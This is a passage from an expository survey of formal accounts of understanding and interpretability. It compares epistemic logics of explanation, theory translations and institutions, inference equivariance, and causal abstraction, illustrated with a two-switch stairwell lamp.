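It follows from the assumption that an agent would be unable to rule out the same set of worlds whichever world in that set were the actual one. Standard epistemic logic makes the same assumption, which implies that people always know what they don't know. Logicians usually accept this as an idealisation, but it is a more serious problem here because it makes the illusion of understanding logically impossible, and that illusion is one of the main reasons to want a formal criterion.

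### What Wei proves

A proof system is sound if whatever it derives from a set of premises follows from them. It is strongly complete if it derives everything that follows from any set of premises, including infinite sets. Wei proves both properties for the version of the logic with a fixed highest standard. If the set of self-evident tautologies is simple enough, this version is also decidable, meaning that a computer can work out whether any formula is valid. In this version, the comparative formula (i ≻ j)φ is an abbreviation, since it is equivalent to "j knows that φ, and i meets some standard that j does not".

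With infinitely many standards, no ordinary proof system can be both sound and strongly complete. For example, the statements "Mia understands why φ better than Tom", "Tom meets the first standard", "Tom meets the second standard", and so on can't all be true, because nobody can do better than someone who meets every standard. But any finite number of them can be true together, since Mia may meet one standard more than the highest one mentioned. A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, so in a sound system it can't derive a contradiction from them. Wei therefore adds a rule with infinitely many premises, which infers that an agent ideally understands if the agent meets every standard, and proves that the enlarged system is sound and strongly complete. In this version, the comparative formula is no longer an abbreviation.

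### Where the grades come from

These theorems hold for any assignment of grades that obeys the rules for combining explanations. Wei lets the user decide what makes one standard stronger than another, and suggests specificity, integration with other knowledge, or how well an explanation holds up when circumstances change. Suppose we swap the two grades in the stairs example, so that "both switches touch the same wire" has grade 2 and the fuller account has grade 1. Tom and Mia now understand equally well, and every theorem still holds. Mia was therefore ranked as understanding better only because of the grades we chose. The degrees in the 2024 logic at least come from counting levels of explanation, which other people can check, although anyone can lengthen a chain by splitting one step into two.

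Using whole numbers also means that, of two people who both know that φ, either one understands better or both understand equally well. The logic therefore cannot represent two people who each understand better in a different respect, whereas the 2024 comparison could.

The logic represents the recipient only by the worlds they cannot rule out and the list of explanations available to them. An explanation has the same grade for everyone. The user of the logic stipulates which explanations are available and cannot derive this from facts about the recipient, such as the words they know, because explanations are labels that contain no words. If an electrician rephrases the wiring explanation for a guest, the two versions are unrelated labels, one available to the guest and the other not.

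Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, present a related logic that treats an explanation as a tree of statements leading step by step from hypotheses to a conclusion. A recipient understands the explanation if and only if they can justify every hypothesis and every step. Suppose Tom is given the explanation "both switches touch wire A, so there is an unbroken path from the supply to the lamp, so the lamp is on", and he can justify the hypothesis but not the first step. The logic puts a placeholder where his justification is missing. The verdict is still only yes or no, but the placeholder shows where he got lost, which an explainer can use to choose what to add. Luo and colleagues prove that a conversation between the two will end with the recipient able to justify the conclusion, as long as the explainer is aware of some explanation that the recipient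 understands. In an extended version, *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, the explainer infers what the recipient lacks from whether they report having understood.

Luo and colleagues also idealise the recipients of explanations less than Wei does. In Wei's logic, an agent who meets the nth standard for φ, and for "φ implies ψ", automatically meets it for ψ. This overstates the understanding of a physics novice who has memorised an explanation of each premise but never combined them. Luo and colleagues drop this assumption, on the grounds that people need explanations because they don't draw every conclusion on their own.

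Even so, everyone in their logic shares the same set of statements. Their example is explaining to young children, in medical terms, why we should drink enough water. One child might not know what a medical term means, while another might know the term but have no reason to believe the statement that uses it. The logic treats both the same way, as lacking a justification for a hypothesis, although the first needs a translation and the second needs evidence.

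## Explanations as theories and translations between vocabularies

Unlike the logics of knowing why, the central proposal treats an explanation as a theory stated in one vocabulary. A recipient can understand it if there is a suitable translation into a vocabulary they already reason in. Most of the difficulty is in specifying which translations are suitable.

### Interpreting one theory in another

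Logicians have had an exact notion of translation since 1953, when Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson published *Undecidable Theories*. An interpretation of a theory T in a theory S replaces each symbol of T with an expression in the vocabulary of S, leaves "and", "not" and the other logical words alone, and turns every theorem of T into a theorem of S. (A theorem is any statement that follows from the theory.) If φ is the translation and e is any sentence in T's vocabulary, then:

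if T entails e, then S entails φ(e)

A translation between theories must turn every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second, and a theory has infinitely many theorems. Goguen and Burstall (1992) prove in *Institutions* that when the translation replaces symbols with symbols, it is enough to check the axioms, the statements from which the rest of the theory follows.

Two small theories can illustrate translation, one about the stairwell lamp and its switches and the other about two whole numbers and their sum. In the switch theory, U1 means that the downstairs switch is up, U2 that the upstairs switch is up, and L that the lamp is on. The theory leaves out the wires, and its only axiom is that L is true if and only if exactly one of U1 and U2 is true. In the number theory, Odd1 means that the first number is odd, Odd2 that the second is odd, and OddSum that the sum is odd. Its axiom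 is that OddSum is true if and only if exactly one of Odd1 and Odd2 is true. Even1 and Even2 are short for "not Odd1" and "not Odd2".

| U1 becomes | U2 becomes | L becomes | The switch axiom becomes | Theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd1 | Odd2 | OddSum | the sum is odd if and only if exactly one of the numbers is odd | yes |
| Odd1 | Odd2 | Odd1 | the first number is odd if and only if exactly one of the numbers is odd | no |
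| Even1 | Even2 | OddSum | the sum is odd if and only if exactly one of the numbers is even | yes |
| OddSum | Odd2 | Odd1 | the first number is odd if and only if exactly one of the sum and the second number is odd | yes |

The translation in the top row turns one axiom into the other, so it carries over every theorem. For example, "if the lamp is on and the downstairs switch is up, the upstairs switch is down" becomes "if the sum is odd and the first number is odd, the second number is even". A guest who knows some arithmetic can work out the second statement and translate it back. Translating "the lamp is on" as "the first number is odd", while translating the switches as before, doesn't work. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the first is odd, but both numbers are odd rather than exactly one.

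"Up" can be translated as "even" just as well as "odd". Suppose an explainer uses "odd" for "up", but the guest takes it to mean "down". When the explainer reports an odd first number and an even second one, the guest pictures both switches in the wrong position but still predicts correctly whether the lamp is on. No theorem can reveal the mistake, because swapping up and down on both switches leaves the lamp's rule unchanged. This is a simple case of non-uniqueness, which is also a problem in interpreting neural networks.

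The translation in the bottom row also passes, but it is worse. It treats the lamp as one of the two numbers and the downstairs switch as their sum. This works because either none or two of U1, U2 and L are true, so the truth value of each follows from those of the other two. But an interpretation that preserves what follows from what may still misrepresent what depends on what. A guest who thinks of the lamp this way will expect the downstairs switch to flip when someone unscrews the bulb. People who think that a shadow determines the height of a flagpole make the same mistake.

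### Truth under a change of vocabulary

Computer scientists needed to translate between logics as well as between theories, because they were using so many logics that Goguen and Burstall speak of a "population explosion". For instance, they wanted to use a theorem-proving program built for one logic on sentences from another. Goguen and Burstall proposed a general template for a logic, which they named an institution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, the name was partly a joke about the conferences and user groups that had grown up around each system.

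An institution consists of:

- vocabularies, and maps from one vocabulary to another;
- for each vocabulary, the sentences that one can write in it;
- for each vocabulary, the structures that give its symbols a meaning;
- a relation, written ⊨, which holds between a structure and a sentence when the structure makes the sentence true.

A map φ from a vocabulary Σ to a vocabulary Σ′ carries sentences forwards, by replacing their symbols. It carries structures backwards, because whatever gives a meaning to the symbols of Σ′ also gives one, through φ, to the symbols of Σ. If M is a structure for Σ′, let M|φ be the structure for Σ that we get in this way. An institution must then satisfy one condition, for every sentence e of Σ and every structure M for Σ′:

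M ⊨ φ(e) if and only if M|φ ⊨ e

Goguen and Burstall's slogan for this is "Truth is invariant under change of notation."

Take the top row of the table again, and let M be the numbers 3 and 4. The first number is odd, the second is even and the sum is odd. Reading the translation backwards, we get a stairwell with the downstairs switch up, the upstairs switch down and the lamp on. The sentence "the lamp is on and the upstairs switch is down" is true in that stairwell, and its translation, "the sum is odd and the second number is even", is true of 3 and 4.

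The condition does not guarantee that a translation is good, because it also holds for the translation that failed. Let M be 3 and 5, and read both U1 and L as Odd1. Reading backwards, we get a stairwell with both switches up and the lamp on. The switch axiom is false in that stairwell, and its translation is false of 3 and 5, as the condition requires. The condition only compares the numbers with the stairwell the translation makes out of them, even if that stairwell violates the switch axiom. To rule out this translation, we need the stricter kind of map that Goguen and Burstall call a theory morphism, which must take every theorem of one theory to a theorem of the other. It is the symbol-for-symbol version of an interpretation.

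Even a bad map preserves inferences in one direction. Goguen and Burstall prove that if e follows from some sentences, then the translation of e follows from their translations. They also point out that the converse can fail. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how, using propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and" and "not". A map that sends both π₁ and π₂ to π turns "not π₁, and π₂" into the contradiction "not π, and π".

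A guest who believes that the stairwell has only one switch would read "the downstairs switch is not up, and the upstairs switch is up" as "the switch is not up, and the switch is up". That is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The guest can therefore reproduce every inference in the original explanation, but can also draw any number of conclusions that the explanation does not support.

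### A definition of understanding

Barbiero and colleagues based their definition of explanation on institutions. For the lamp, the one-line rule would be what they call a syntactic explanation (a set of sentences), and a table of the lamp's state for each position of the switches would be a semantic one (a structure). In September 2023, they wrote only that maps between vocabularies are a step toward studying understanding, and listed "understandability" among the notions still to be defined.

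Their April 2023 version, subtitled *A Unifying Formalism of Structures and Semantics*, states that an agent that gives explanations in a vocabulary Σ′ can understand an explanation in a vocabulary Σ if and only if there is a map from Σ to Σ′. The abstract of the 2024 publication mentions a definition of "explanation" but not one of understanding.

The idea behind the April definition is sensible. People think about images in terms of shapes and colours, so an explanation in terms of individual pixels may mean nothing to them, however accurate it is. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that human understanding depends less on how an explainable AI system is built than on whether its vocabulary maps onto ours. They also allow for partial understanding, when a map covers only some of the symbols. A map from the electrician's vocabulary to the vocabulary of numbers, for example, could cover the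 switches and the lamp but not wire A. Understanding would then come in degrees, but one of two people need not understand more than the other, since each person's map might cover words the other's leaves out.

As a definition, though, this is far too weak. In propositional logic, any function from one set of symbols to another counts as a map between vocabularies, so the failed translation of the lamp counts. Such a function exists whenever the recipient has at least one symbol, because we can send everything to that symbol. By this definition, someone whose only statement was "it is raining" could understand every explanation written in propositional logic. First-order logic, which has symbols for properties and relations, is a little stricter because a map has to send a relation between two things to another relation between two things, but any such relation will do.

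The definition also depends only on an explanation's vocabulary, not on what the explanation says. Anyone who can understand one explanation in a given vocabulary can therefore understand all of them, whether they are true or false, trivial or hard.

An obvious repair is to require an interpretation instead, and to add the converse condition, which the guest with one switch violated. This gives the following central proposal.

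*A recipient who reasons with a theory S can understand an explanation T if and only if there is a translation φ such that, for every sentence e in T's vocabulary, T entails e if and only if S entails φ(e).*

A guest who knows arithmetic can understand the switch theory by this standard. The person who can only say "it is raining" can't, because they can describe only two possibilities, rain and no rain, and the switches have four combinations of positions. The guest learns from the explanation that the switches and the lamp behave like two numbers and their sum. This is a translation, and it teaches the guest nothing new about numbers.

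The repaired version suits explanations that model something unfamiliar on something familiar. It fits less well when an explanation contains new information. Someone who hears that a house burnt down because of faulty wiring could not have derived this from what they already believed, so their S doesn't entail it under any natural translation. We could apply the requirement only to the general rules that connect faulty wiring with fires, and let the particular facts be new. Even that is too strict for a student who is learning a law of physics for the first time and has to add it to S before reasoning with it.

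### Explanations of parts and wholes

Translations face a further test when the system has several parts, such as the layers of a neural network, each of which works on the output of the one before. It would be convenient to explain each layer separately and then combine the explanations. *Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail and gives a condition that provably prevents the failure.

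The functions they explain take and produce numbers between 0 and 1, which say how strongly some feature is present. The explanations are formulas that use only "true" and "false". The translation is rounding: 0.5 or more becomes true, and anything less becomes false. Consider a function that adds two inputs and stops at 1:

f(x, y) = min(1, x + y)

For the inputs 0.2 and 0.2, the output is 0.4, which rounds to false. For 0.2 and 0.4, it is 0.6, which rounds to true. But both input pairs round to "false, false", so the formula "not x and not y" would have to explain opposite outputs.

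Fioravanti and colleagues call a function coherent if this never happens. If δ stands for rounding, and x now stands for all the inputs together, the condition is:

δ(f(x)) = δ(f(δ(x)))

On the left, we run the function on the exact inputs and round the result. On the right, we do the same but round the inputs first. (Inference equivariance is a condition of the same general form, with a person's reasoning in place of the rounded calculation.) If the two sides always agree, each combination of true and false inputs has exactly one answer, so we can write the answers as a truth table and turn the table into a formula.

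Coherence also lets explanations combine. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that a chain of coherent functions is itself coherent, and that the map from coherent functions to their true-or-false versions is a functor. This means that the true-or-false version of "first f, then g" is the true-or-false version of f followed by that of g. Anyone who has correct formulas for two coherent layers can therefore combine them into a correct formula for both layers together.

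To see what happens otherwise, suppose f outputs 0.2 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for all others, while g outputs 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for anything larger. If we try each function on 0 and 1 and round the results, both seem to follow the rule "the output is true exactly when the input is true", and combining the two rules gives the same rule. But the real chain turns 0 into 0.2 and then 0.2 into 1, so its output is always true. The mismatch arises because g isn't coherent. It treats 0.2 differently from 0, although both round to false.

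Many functions are not coherent, and Fioravanti and colleagues describe two ways to repair them. One adds an extra input that supplies the answer wherever rounding would mislead. The other replaces the output in those places with the output of a coherent function. They also prove that no repair that leaves coherent functions unchanged can always give the same result whether it is applied to a whole chain or to each part before the parts are joined. To avoid this problem, they group together all functions that have the same repaired version and chain the repaired versions. The guarantee then applies to the repaired function, which may differ from the original in exactly the places where the original was hard to explain.

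The researchers tested these ideas on two artificial tasks, using networks designed to produce logical formulas along with their answers. They trained each network on 1,000 points and tested it on 1,000 more, which they placed near the difficult boundaries. The first task was the lamp's rule, with inputs between 0 and 1 instead of switches. The network was right on 95.5 percent of the test points and produced the correct formula, "x and not y, or y and not x", which was right on 94.8 percent. This rule is already coherent, and the researchers also rewarded coherence during training.

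The second task was the capped sum, which is not coherent. The network was right on 88.4 percent of the test points, but its explanations were poor. For false answers it gave "not y", which was right on 67.1 percent. For true answers it gave "x or not x", which is true of everything but scored 75.7 percent, presumably because about that many of the points belonged to the true class. An empty explanation can therefore score higher on accuracy than one that at least mentions a relevant input.

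Adding an input, nc, for the points where rounding misleads raised the score to 83.8 percent, with "x or nc" as the formula for true answers. But a recipient who sees only the rounded values of x and y cannot tell whether nc is true without going back to the exact numbers. The formula also leaves out y. If x is 0.2 and y is 0.7, the sum is 0.9 and the answer should be true, but x and nc are both false. Neither experiment involved people, so the results can show whether the formulas match the networks but not whether anyone understands them.

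### Translations that don't help

An inconsistent theory S interprets every theory T. Because S entails every sentence, any translation turns the theorems of T into theorems of S, even one that maps the lamp to the first number. If understanding required only an interpretation, a person with inconsistent beliefs would understand every explanation. The converse requirement in the repaired proposal blocks this, because an inconsistent S also entails the translations of sentences that do not follow from T.

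Unfortunately, it blocks too much. Almost everyone has a few beliefs that contradict each other, and someone with contradictory beliefs about their pension can still understand how a lamp works. S therefore has to contain only the beliefs the recipient uses when reasoning about the subject being explained, and logic alone doesn't tell us how to find those.

A translation can also be correct but far too long. Suppose a stairwell has 20 switches, and the lamp is on when an odd number of them are up. To explain this to someone who has words for each switch but no notion of odd and even, we list the combinations of positions that light the lamp. With two switches, the list has two entries, one with only the first switch up and one with only the second up. Each further switch doubles the list, so for 20 switches it has 524,288 entries, each giving the position of every switch. The explanations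 from the networks in the experiments above have this format, with alternatives joined by "or". The list has the same consequences for the switches and the lamp as the original sentence, but nobody could learn it, let alone notice from it that flipping any switch changes the lamp.

Even translations of reasonable length can fail to preserve understanding. The best examples come from Hunt (2020), whose *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations* argues that two formulations of a theory can provide the same explanations but different understanding. Hunt calls two formulations equivalent if they agree about everything we could measure and we can translate each into the other without losing physical information. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are equivalent in this sense, at least for a large class of systems. The wiring and odd-number descriptions of the lamp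 are not, since nothing in the odd-number description corresponds to wire A.

Both can describe a planet of mass m moving around the sun. Let r be its distance from the sun, v the rate at which the distance changes, ω the rate at which its angle around the sun changes, and V(r) its potential energy. The Lagrangian formulation works with positions and rates of change, and starts from this function:

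½m(v² + r²ω²) − V(r)

The Hamiltonian formulation replaces the rates with momenta. Here these are p = mv and the angular momentum J = mr²ω, and the function is:

p²/2m + J²/2mr² + V(r)

The first leads to two equations of motion that involve accelerations, and the second leads to four simpler ones that involve only rates of change. Both sets of equations describe exactly the same orbits.

Neither function contains the angle itself, so J stays constant in both formulations. In the Hamiltonian, we can therefore replace J with a fixed number, which leaves a problem about distance alone. The Lagrangian instead contains ω, the rate at which the angle changes, and ω varies because the planet moves around faster when it is closer to the sun. If we replace ω in the Lagrangian with J/mr² and treat J as fixed, we get an equation in which a term that should push the planet outwards pulls it inwards.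 So a student may derive the orbit from the Lagrangian and still miss that the problem reduces to one about distance, which is easy to see in the Hamiltonian.

Hunt uses such cases against Khalifa's view that an account of how we know explanations covers everything important about understanding why. Hunt argues that equivalent formulations provide the same explanations, because they agree completely about the world and an explanation consists of facts about the world, such as the reasons why something happened. But someone can understand an orbit through the Lagrangian without understanding it through the Hamiltonian, and it takes real insight to show that the two are equivalent. So understanding can differ without any difference in explanation. Hunt thinks this difference comes from how a formulation organises the information. Unlike earlier critics, Hunt doesn't rely on any special ability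 to grasp explanations, so Khalifa's reply to those critics doesn't apply.

The second step is open to dispute. If an explanation is a set of sentences, as Barbiero and colleagues propose, the two formulations provide different explanations and Khalifa's view survives. But the argument then becomes a stronger objection to the central proposal. Each formulation can be translated into the other in a way that preserves everything that follows from it. The proposal therefore implies that anyone who can reason with the Lagrangian counts as able to understand the Hamiltonian, even if they have never seen the translation, couldn't have found it, and so get no help from it.

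### Understanding relative to a vocabulary

Defenders of the proposal can answer Hunt by dropping the assumption that a person either understands an orbit or doesn't. The online post *Understanding is translation* argues that "understand" is a two-place word, so we should ask whether someone can translate between X and some particular Y, rather than whether they understand X. In its first example, most programmers can translate a loop in a computer program into the sequence of steps the computer will carry out. Fewer have noticed that the simplest way to translate a loop into machine code takes two jump instructions, one conditional and one unconditional, but it would be odd to conclude that the others don't understand loops.

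In another example, one friend can tell what people feel from their faces but can't draw them, while another can draw faces but not read them. There is no single answer to who understands faces better. The same goes for a student who can translate orbits into the Lagrangian formulation and another who uses the Hamiltonian. The post is also about which translations a person *can* carry out, whereas Barbiero and colleagues write about which translations exist. Considering what a person can translate deals with the list of half a million switch positions, because nobody can carry out that translation, and with the student who has never seen how the two formulations of mechanics are related.

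But this definition depends heavily on the choice of Y. In another of the post's examples, a bilingual person translates a Japanese sentence containing the word "integral" into English without knowing what an integral is, so someone can translate perfectly between X and Y and understand neither. The advice to teachers avoids this by requiring a Y that the students already understand, and then drilling them on translation in both directions. This is sound teaching advice, but as a definition of understanding it is circular unless there is some Y for which understanding consists in something other than a further translation. The post's examples suggest that it might consist in doing something that someone else can check for correctness. A child translates numbers into amounts of apples, and a self-taught singer translates heard notes into sung ones.

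Requiring translation in both directions also distinguishes the two opposite readings of the switches. A guest who takes "odd" to mean "down" will predict the lamp correctly every time, and no question about numbers will reveal the misunderstanding. But if the explainer asks the guest to set the switches to "odd, even", the guest will put the downstairs switch down and the upstairs switch up, the opposite of what the explainer meant.

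## Matching a system's outputs to a person's inferences

A translation between two theories can be perfect even if both are wrong about the world. Comparing a person's conclusions with what the system does avoids this problem. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition based on this comparison. The definition resembles Tarski's interpretation of one theory in another, but replaces the explained theory with a function from inputs to outputs.

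Let m be the system, h the user's way of drawing conclusions, and τ a translation from the system's terms into the user's. The system is interpretable to the user through τ if, for every input x:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Running the system and translating its output must give the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. Barbiero and colleagues call this condition inference equivariance.

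### The square for the lamp

The condition is easier to picture as a square, with the system's input at the top left, its output at the top right, and the user's versions of both directly below. Going across the top and then down must give the same answer, in the bottom right corner, as going down and then across the bottom.

In the stairwell lamp example, the input is which wire each of the two switches touches, and the output is whether current reaches the lamp. The guest thinks only about which switches are up, and expects the lamp to be on when exactly one is. For the downstairs switch, "touches wire A" translates as "up" and "touches wire B" as "down", while for the upstairs switch these translations are reversed. "Current" translates as "on".

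| Wires touched (downstairs, upstairs) | System's output | Output, translated | Input, translated | Guest's inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A | no current | off | down, down | none up, so off |
| A, A | current | on | up, down | one up, so on |
| B, B | current | on | down, up | one up, so on |
| A, B | no current | off | up, up | two up, so off |

The translated output agrees with the guest's inference in every row, so the square commutes and the wiring is interpretable to this guest. The phlogiston theory fails the same test because someone who believes it would expect a metal to weigh less after burning, but the metal weighs more.

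The idea is close to an informal definition from 2016, under which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently" predict its results. Barbiero and colleagues believe their definition captures this formally. It covers correctness but not efficiency, because it sets no limit on how long h may take.

A single square also doesn't represent the explanation separately. The explanation is whatever gives the user a suitable τ and h. But explanations of AI systems are often simplified models of the system, and for these Barbiero and colleagues stack two squares. The upper one compares the system with the simplified model, and the lower one compares the simplified model with the user. Suppose an electrician tells the guest that the lamp is on whenever any switch is up. If the guest follows this rule perfectly, the lower square closes in all four rows, but the upper one fails when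 both switches are up. If a student has memorised a correct rule but can't apply it, the upper square closes and the lower one doesn't.

Stacking the squares thus separates the correctness of an explanation from the recipient's grasp of it. It also shows how someone can predict accurately for the wrong reasons, as some participants did in the experiment with the coloured bands. The hurried rule gives the wrong answer when both switches are up, so a guest who misapplies it in that case will say "off" and be right.

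### Degrees, users and the cost of checking

If the square closes for only some inputs, the system is partly interpretable. Suppose Ana thinks only the downstairs switch matters, Ben thinks only the upstairs switch matters, and Cleo thinks either switch is enough to turn on the lamp. Ana is right whenever the upstairs switch is down, and Ben is right whenever the downstairs switch is down. Cleo is right in all of those settings and wrong only when both switches are up, so she does better than either of them. Ana and Ben each get two settings right, but not the same two. If we compare the sets of inputs instead of counting them, neither ranks above the other, as a criterion ought to conclude when each person gets some inputs right that the other gets wrong.

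A second drawback of counting is that it gives every input the same weight. Cleo will rarely be wrong if the residents rarely leave both switches up.

Interpretability is also relative to the user. The same wiring is interpretable to a guest who can tell odd from even but not to a toddler who can't, and under the definition, no wiring is interpretable in itself. The definition therefore meets another condition that the arguments from cases supported, that a criterion must take into account who receives the explanation.

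Checking the square on every row is impractical for systems with many inputs. The lamp has four rows, but a system with D yes-or-no inputs has 2^D. For D = 100 that is about 1.3 × 10^30 rows, which would take a computer about 40 trillion years to check at a billion rows per second. Random testing is much faster but less conclusive. If a user predicts 1,000 randomly chosen rows without a mistake, we can be about 95 percent confident that they would be wrong on fewer than 0.3 percent of all rows. That could still be more than 10^27 rows, and the estimate doesn't apply to inputs selected in a different way.

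### Concepts and sound translations

Barbiero and colleagues shorten the table by replacing the raw inputs with a smaller number of concepts. Once we know the concepts, no further detail of the input must help us predict the output. For example, to tell whether a picture of a digit shows an even number, we need to know which digit it is but not the colour of each pixel.

In this definition, a concept pairs a set of sentences with a set of objects. The objects are exactly those of which all the sentences are true, and the sentences are exactly those true of all the objects. In the lamp example, the available objects are the four settings, and the available sentences are "the downstairs switch is up", "the upstairs switch is up", "the lamp is on" and "an odd number of switches is up". "The lamp is on" is true in the two middle rows of the table. "An odd number of switches is up" is also true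 in both, so the concept that covers those two settings has to include both sentences. Adding "the downstairs switch is up" gives a narrower concept that covers only one setting.

A translation is sound if it turns each sentence into one that is true of the same objects. In the paper's example, translating "red" into Latin as "rubrum" is sound, but as "unum" ("one") is not. For the lamp, we can soundly translate "the lamp is on" as "an odd number of switches is up", but not as "the downstairs switch is up". Whether a translation is sound depends on which objects we consider. If we only looked at the lamp with the upstairs switch down, "the downstairs switch is up" would also seem a sound translation.

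With these definitions, Barbiero and colleagues state a theorem: we can check inference equivariance in fewer steps than the full table requires if and only if

- there are K concepts, fewer than the D inputs, that retain everything relevant to the output;
- the translation is sound for every concept and for the output.

Ten yes-or-no concepts give only 1,024 rows, however many inputs lie behind them.

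The saving is smaller than it looks, because the theorem assumes the translation is sound and doesn't count the work of establishing that. If a tower has 100 switches for one lamp, the single concept "an odd number of switches is up" settles whether the lamp is on, which leaves two rows to check. But someone still has to check that the system's version of this concept holds in the same settings as the guest's, and there are 1.3 × 10^30 settings.

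The "only if" half of the theorem assumes that listing rows is the only way to check. Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann describe another way, which is to define a structure-preserving map for only a few basic operations. When operations combine, the rest of the map follows. In the tower, the basic operations are the 100 flips. An electrician can see from the wiring that each switch reverses the lamp whatever the positions of the others, so it is enough to inspect the 100 switches and try one setting. This works only for someone who can look inside the system, because a visitor who can only flip switches and watch the lamp has no guarantee that every switch always reverses it.

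A sound translation can also mislead. Suppose a system labels pictures in Latin but uses "unum" ("one") for pictures of 0 and "nulla" ("none") for pictures of 1. If we translate "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one", the square closes, but anyone who knows Latin will misread the labels. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that choosing between such translations takes more information, which could come from comparing the labels with the pictures one concept at a time. The guest who takes "odd" to mean "down" has the same problem.

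### Between input and output

The guest who counts switches passes the test without knowing there are any wires. An account of understanding should at least be able to distinguish this guest from an electrician.

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, interpret the parts of a model as well as its inputs and outputs. They draw a model as a diagram in which boxes represent processes and the lines joining them represent variables. In one of their examples, the season affects both a garden sprinkler and the rain, these two determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is. An interpretation maps the variables and processes to "human-friendly" terms. It can also give meanings to particular values, so that 0 means the sprinkler is off and 1 means it is on. Some parts or values may have no interpretation. A typical neural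 network can have the same kind of diagram, but most of its boxes will have no interpretation.

Tull and colleagues admit that their definition isn't fully formal, because they don't specify what makes a term human-friendly. This is a serious omission in an account of understanding, since "human-friendly" is the definition's only link to the recipient. Another weakness is that the human terms don't have to combine, so someone could name every box in the sprinkler diagram without knowing whether the ground is wetter in autumn. Tull and colleagues mention a stricter version in which the terms combine as the parts do, but they don't require it because most of the AI models they have in mind lack such terms.

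Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann's account is concerned only with how steps combine. It is the most general of those compared here, since the two domains can be anything in which one step can follow another. One of their examples is an old puzzle in which two white knights and two black knights have to swap places on a three-by-three chessboard. Few people can solve it in their heads. But the knight's moves connect the eight outer squares in a ring, so we can draw those squares around a circle in the order the moves connect them. To solve the puzzle, we then slide each knight four steps around the circle, which takes 16 moves in all.

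If we instead number the squares row by row and place the numbers around the circle in their usual order, the lines between them form a tangle. Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann correctly attribute this to the order of the numbers, which has nothing to do with how knights move. But both drawings record exactly the same moves and satisfy the equation for a structure-preserving map, so the equation can't explain why only one of them helps. The difference lies in how much work each drawing leaves to the person. Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann reject every narrowing of their account, which rules out adding a condition about that work.

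### When interventions must match too

Flipping a switch is an intervention, so the square for the lamp already covers some interventions, but it doesn't cover interference with anything between the switches and the lamp. Causal abstraction covers that too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which a map takes the states of a detailed system to those of a simpler one. Every state of the simpler system must correspond to some state of the detailed one. Every intervention that we allow on the simpler system must also have a matching intervention on the detailed system. Intervening on the detailed system and then applying the map must lead to the same states as intervening on the simpler system directly.

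The abstraction is constructive if each variable of the simpler system depends on a separate group of parts in the detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks this kind of abstraction into three operations. To get from the wiring to the word "odd", we leave out the wires, merge the two switches into one variable with four values, and then merge those values so that "down, down" and "up, up" become "even" and the other two become "odd". In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), the match holds between kinds of intervention, such as "set this variable" and "set that group of parts", before anyone fills in particular values.

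To see what the extra requirement does, add the third switch on the landing, which crosses the two wires over when it is up. Here are two methods of predicting the lamp:

- *Bottom first.* Work out whether an odd number of the two lower switches (downstairs and landing) is up. The lamp is on if either that number is odd or the upstairs switch is up, but not both.
- *Ends first.* Work out whether an odd number of the two end switches (downstairs and upstairs) is up. The lamp is on if either that number is odd or the landing switch is up, but not both.

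Both methods are right in all eight settings, so both satisfy inference equivariance. The intermediate result of the bottom-first method also corresponds to something in the wiring, because the number is odd exactly when the part of wire A above the landing is live. An electrician can cut both wires there and connect the upper part of wire A directly to the supply. With the intermediate result set to "odd", the bottom-first method correctly predicts that the lamp will now be on only if the upstairs switch is down. But no wire is live exactly when an odd number of the end switches is up. The ends-first method therefore has no matching place to intervene, so only the bottom-first method is a constructive abstraction of the wiring.

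Barbiero and colleagues drew on causal abstraction but left out this requirement to make fewer assumptions. They suggest that their definition might be the more general one, since reasoning about an intervention is also a kind of inference. That works if we count interventions among the inputs, but the table then needs a row for every possible intervention on the wires.

### Is the criterion too cheap?

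Barbiero and colleagues grant that any function is interpretable in principle, because some τ and h will always make the square close. We can find them without learning anything about the system, by translating every input and every output as the same word. Requiring different outputs to have different translations would block this, but we could then translate an input as "bright" if the lamp would be on and as "dark" if it would be off, so that the user only has to infer "on" from "bright". This closes the square for any system with a yes-or-no output, because whoever supplies the translation has already worked out the output. A guest would therefore meet the criterion if an electrician told them whether the lamp would be on.

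The mathematician Max Newman made a version of this objection in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's argument that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that any collection with enough things in it has any structure we like. For example, if we pair each of four coins with a different setting of the two switches, and call two coins "neighbours" when a single flip leads from one setting to the other, the coins have the structure of the stairwell. Someone who learns only that some relation gives the coins this structure has learnt no more than that there are at least four of them.

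Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued similarly against simple theories of what it is for a physical system to compute. A rock passes through many slightly different physical states as it warms in the sun. We can make it count as running a program that alternates between states P and Q by letting "P" stand for the rock's first and third states and "Q" for its second and fourth.

Many philosophers expected causal requirements to solve this problem, since nobody could use the rock to find out what the program would do from a different starting state. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that they don't, because under minimal conditions every neural network implements every algorithm if the map between them is completely unconstrained.

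One neuron often helps to represent several things at once, so researchers can't assign each variable its own group of neurons. Instead, they recode the activity in each layer of the network with a reversible function and look for separate groups in the recoded version. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, if any reversible function is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. Roughly, different inputs must produce different activity inside the network, and the network must be able to produce every output.

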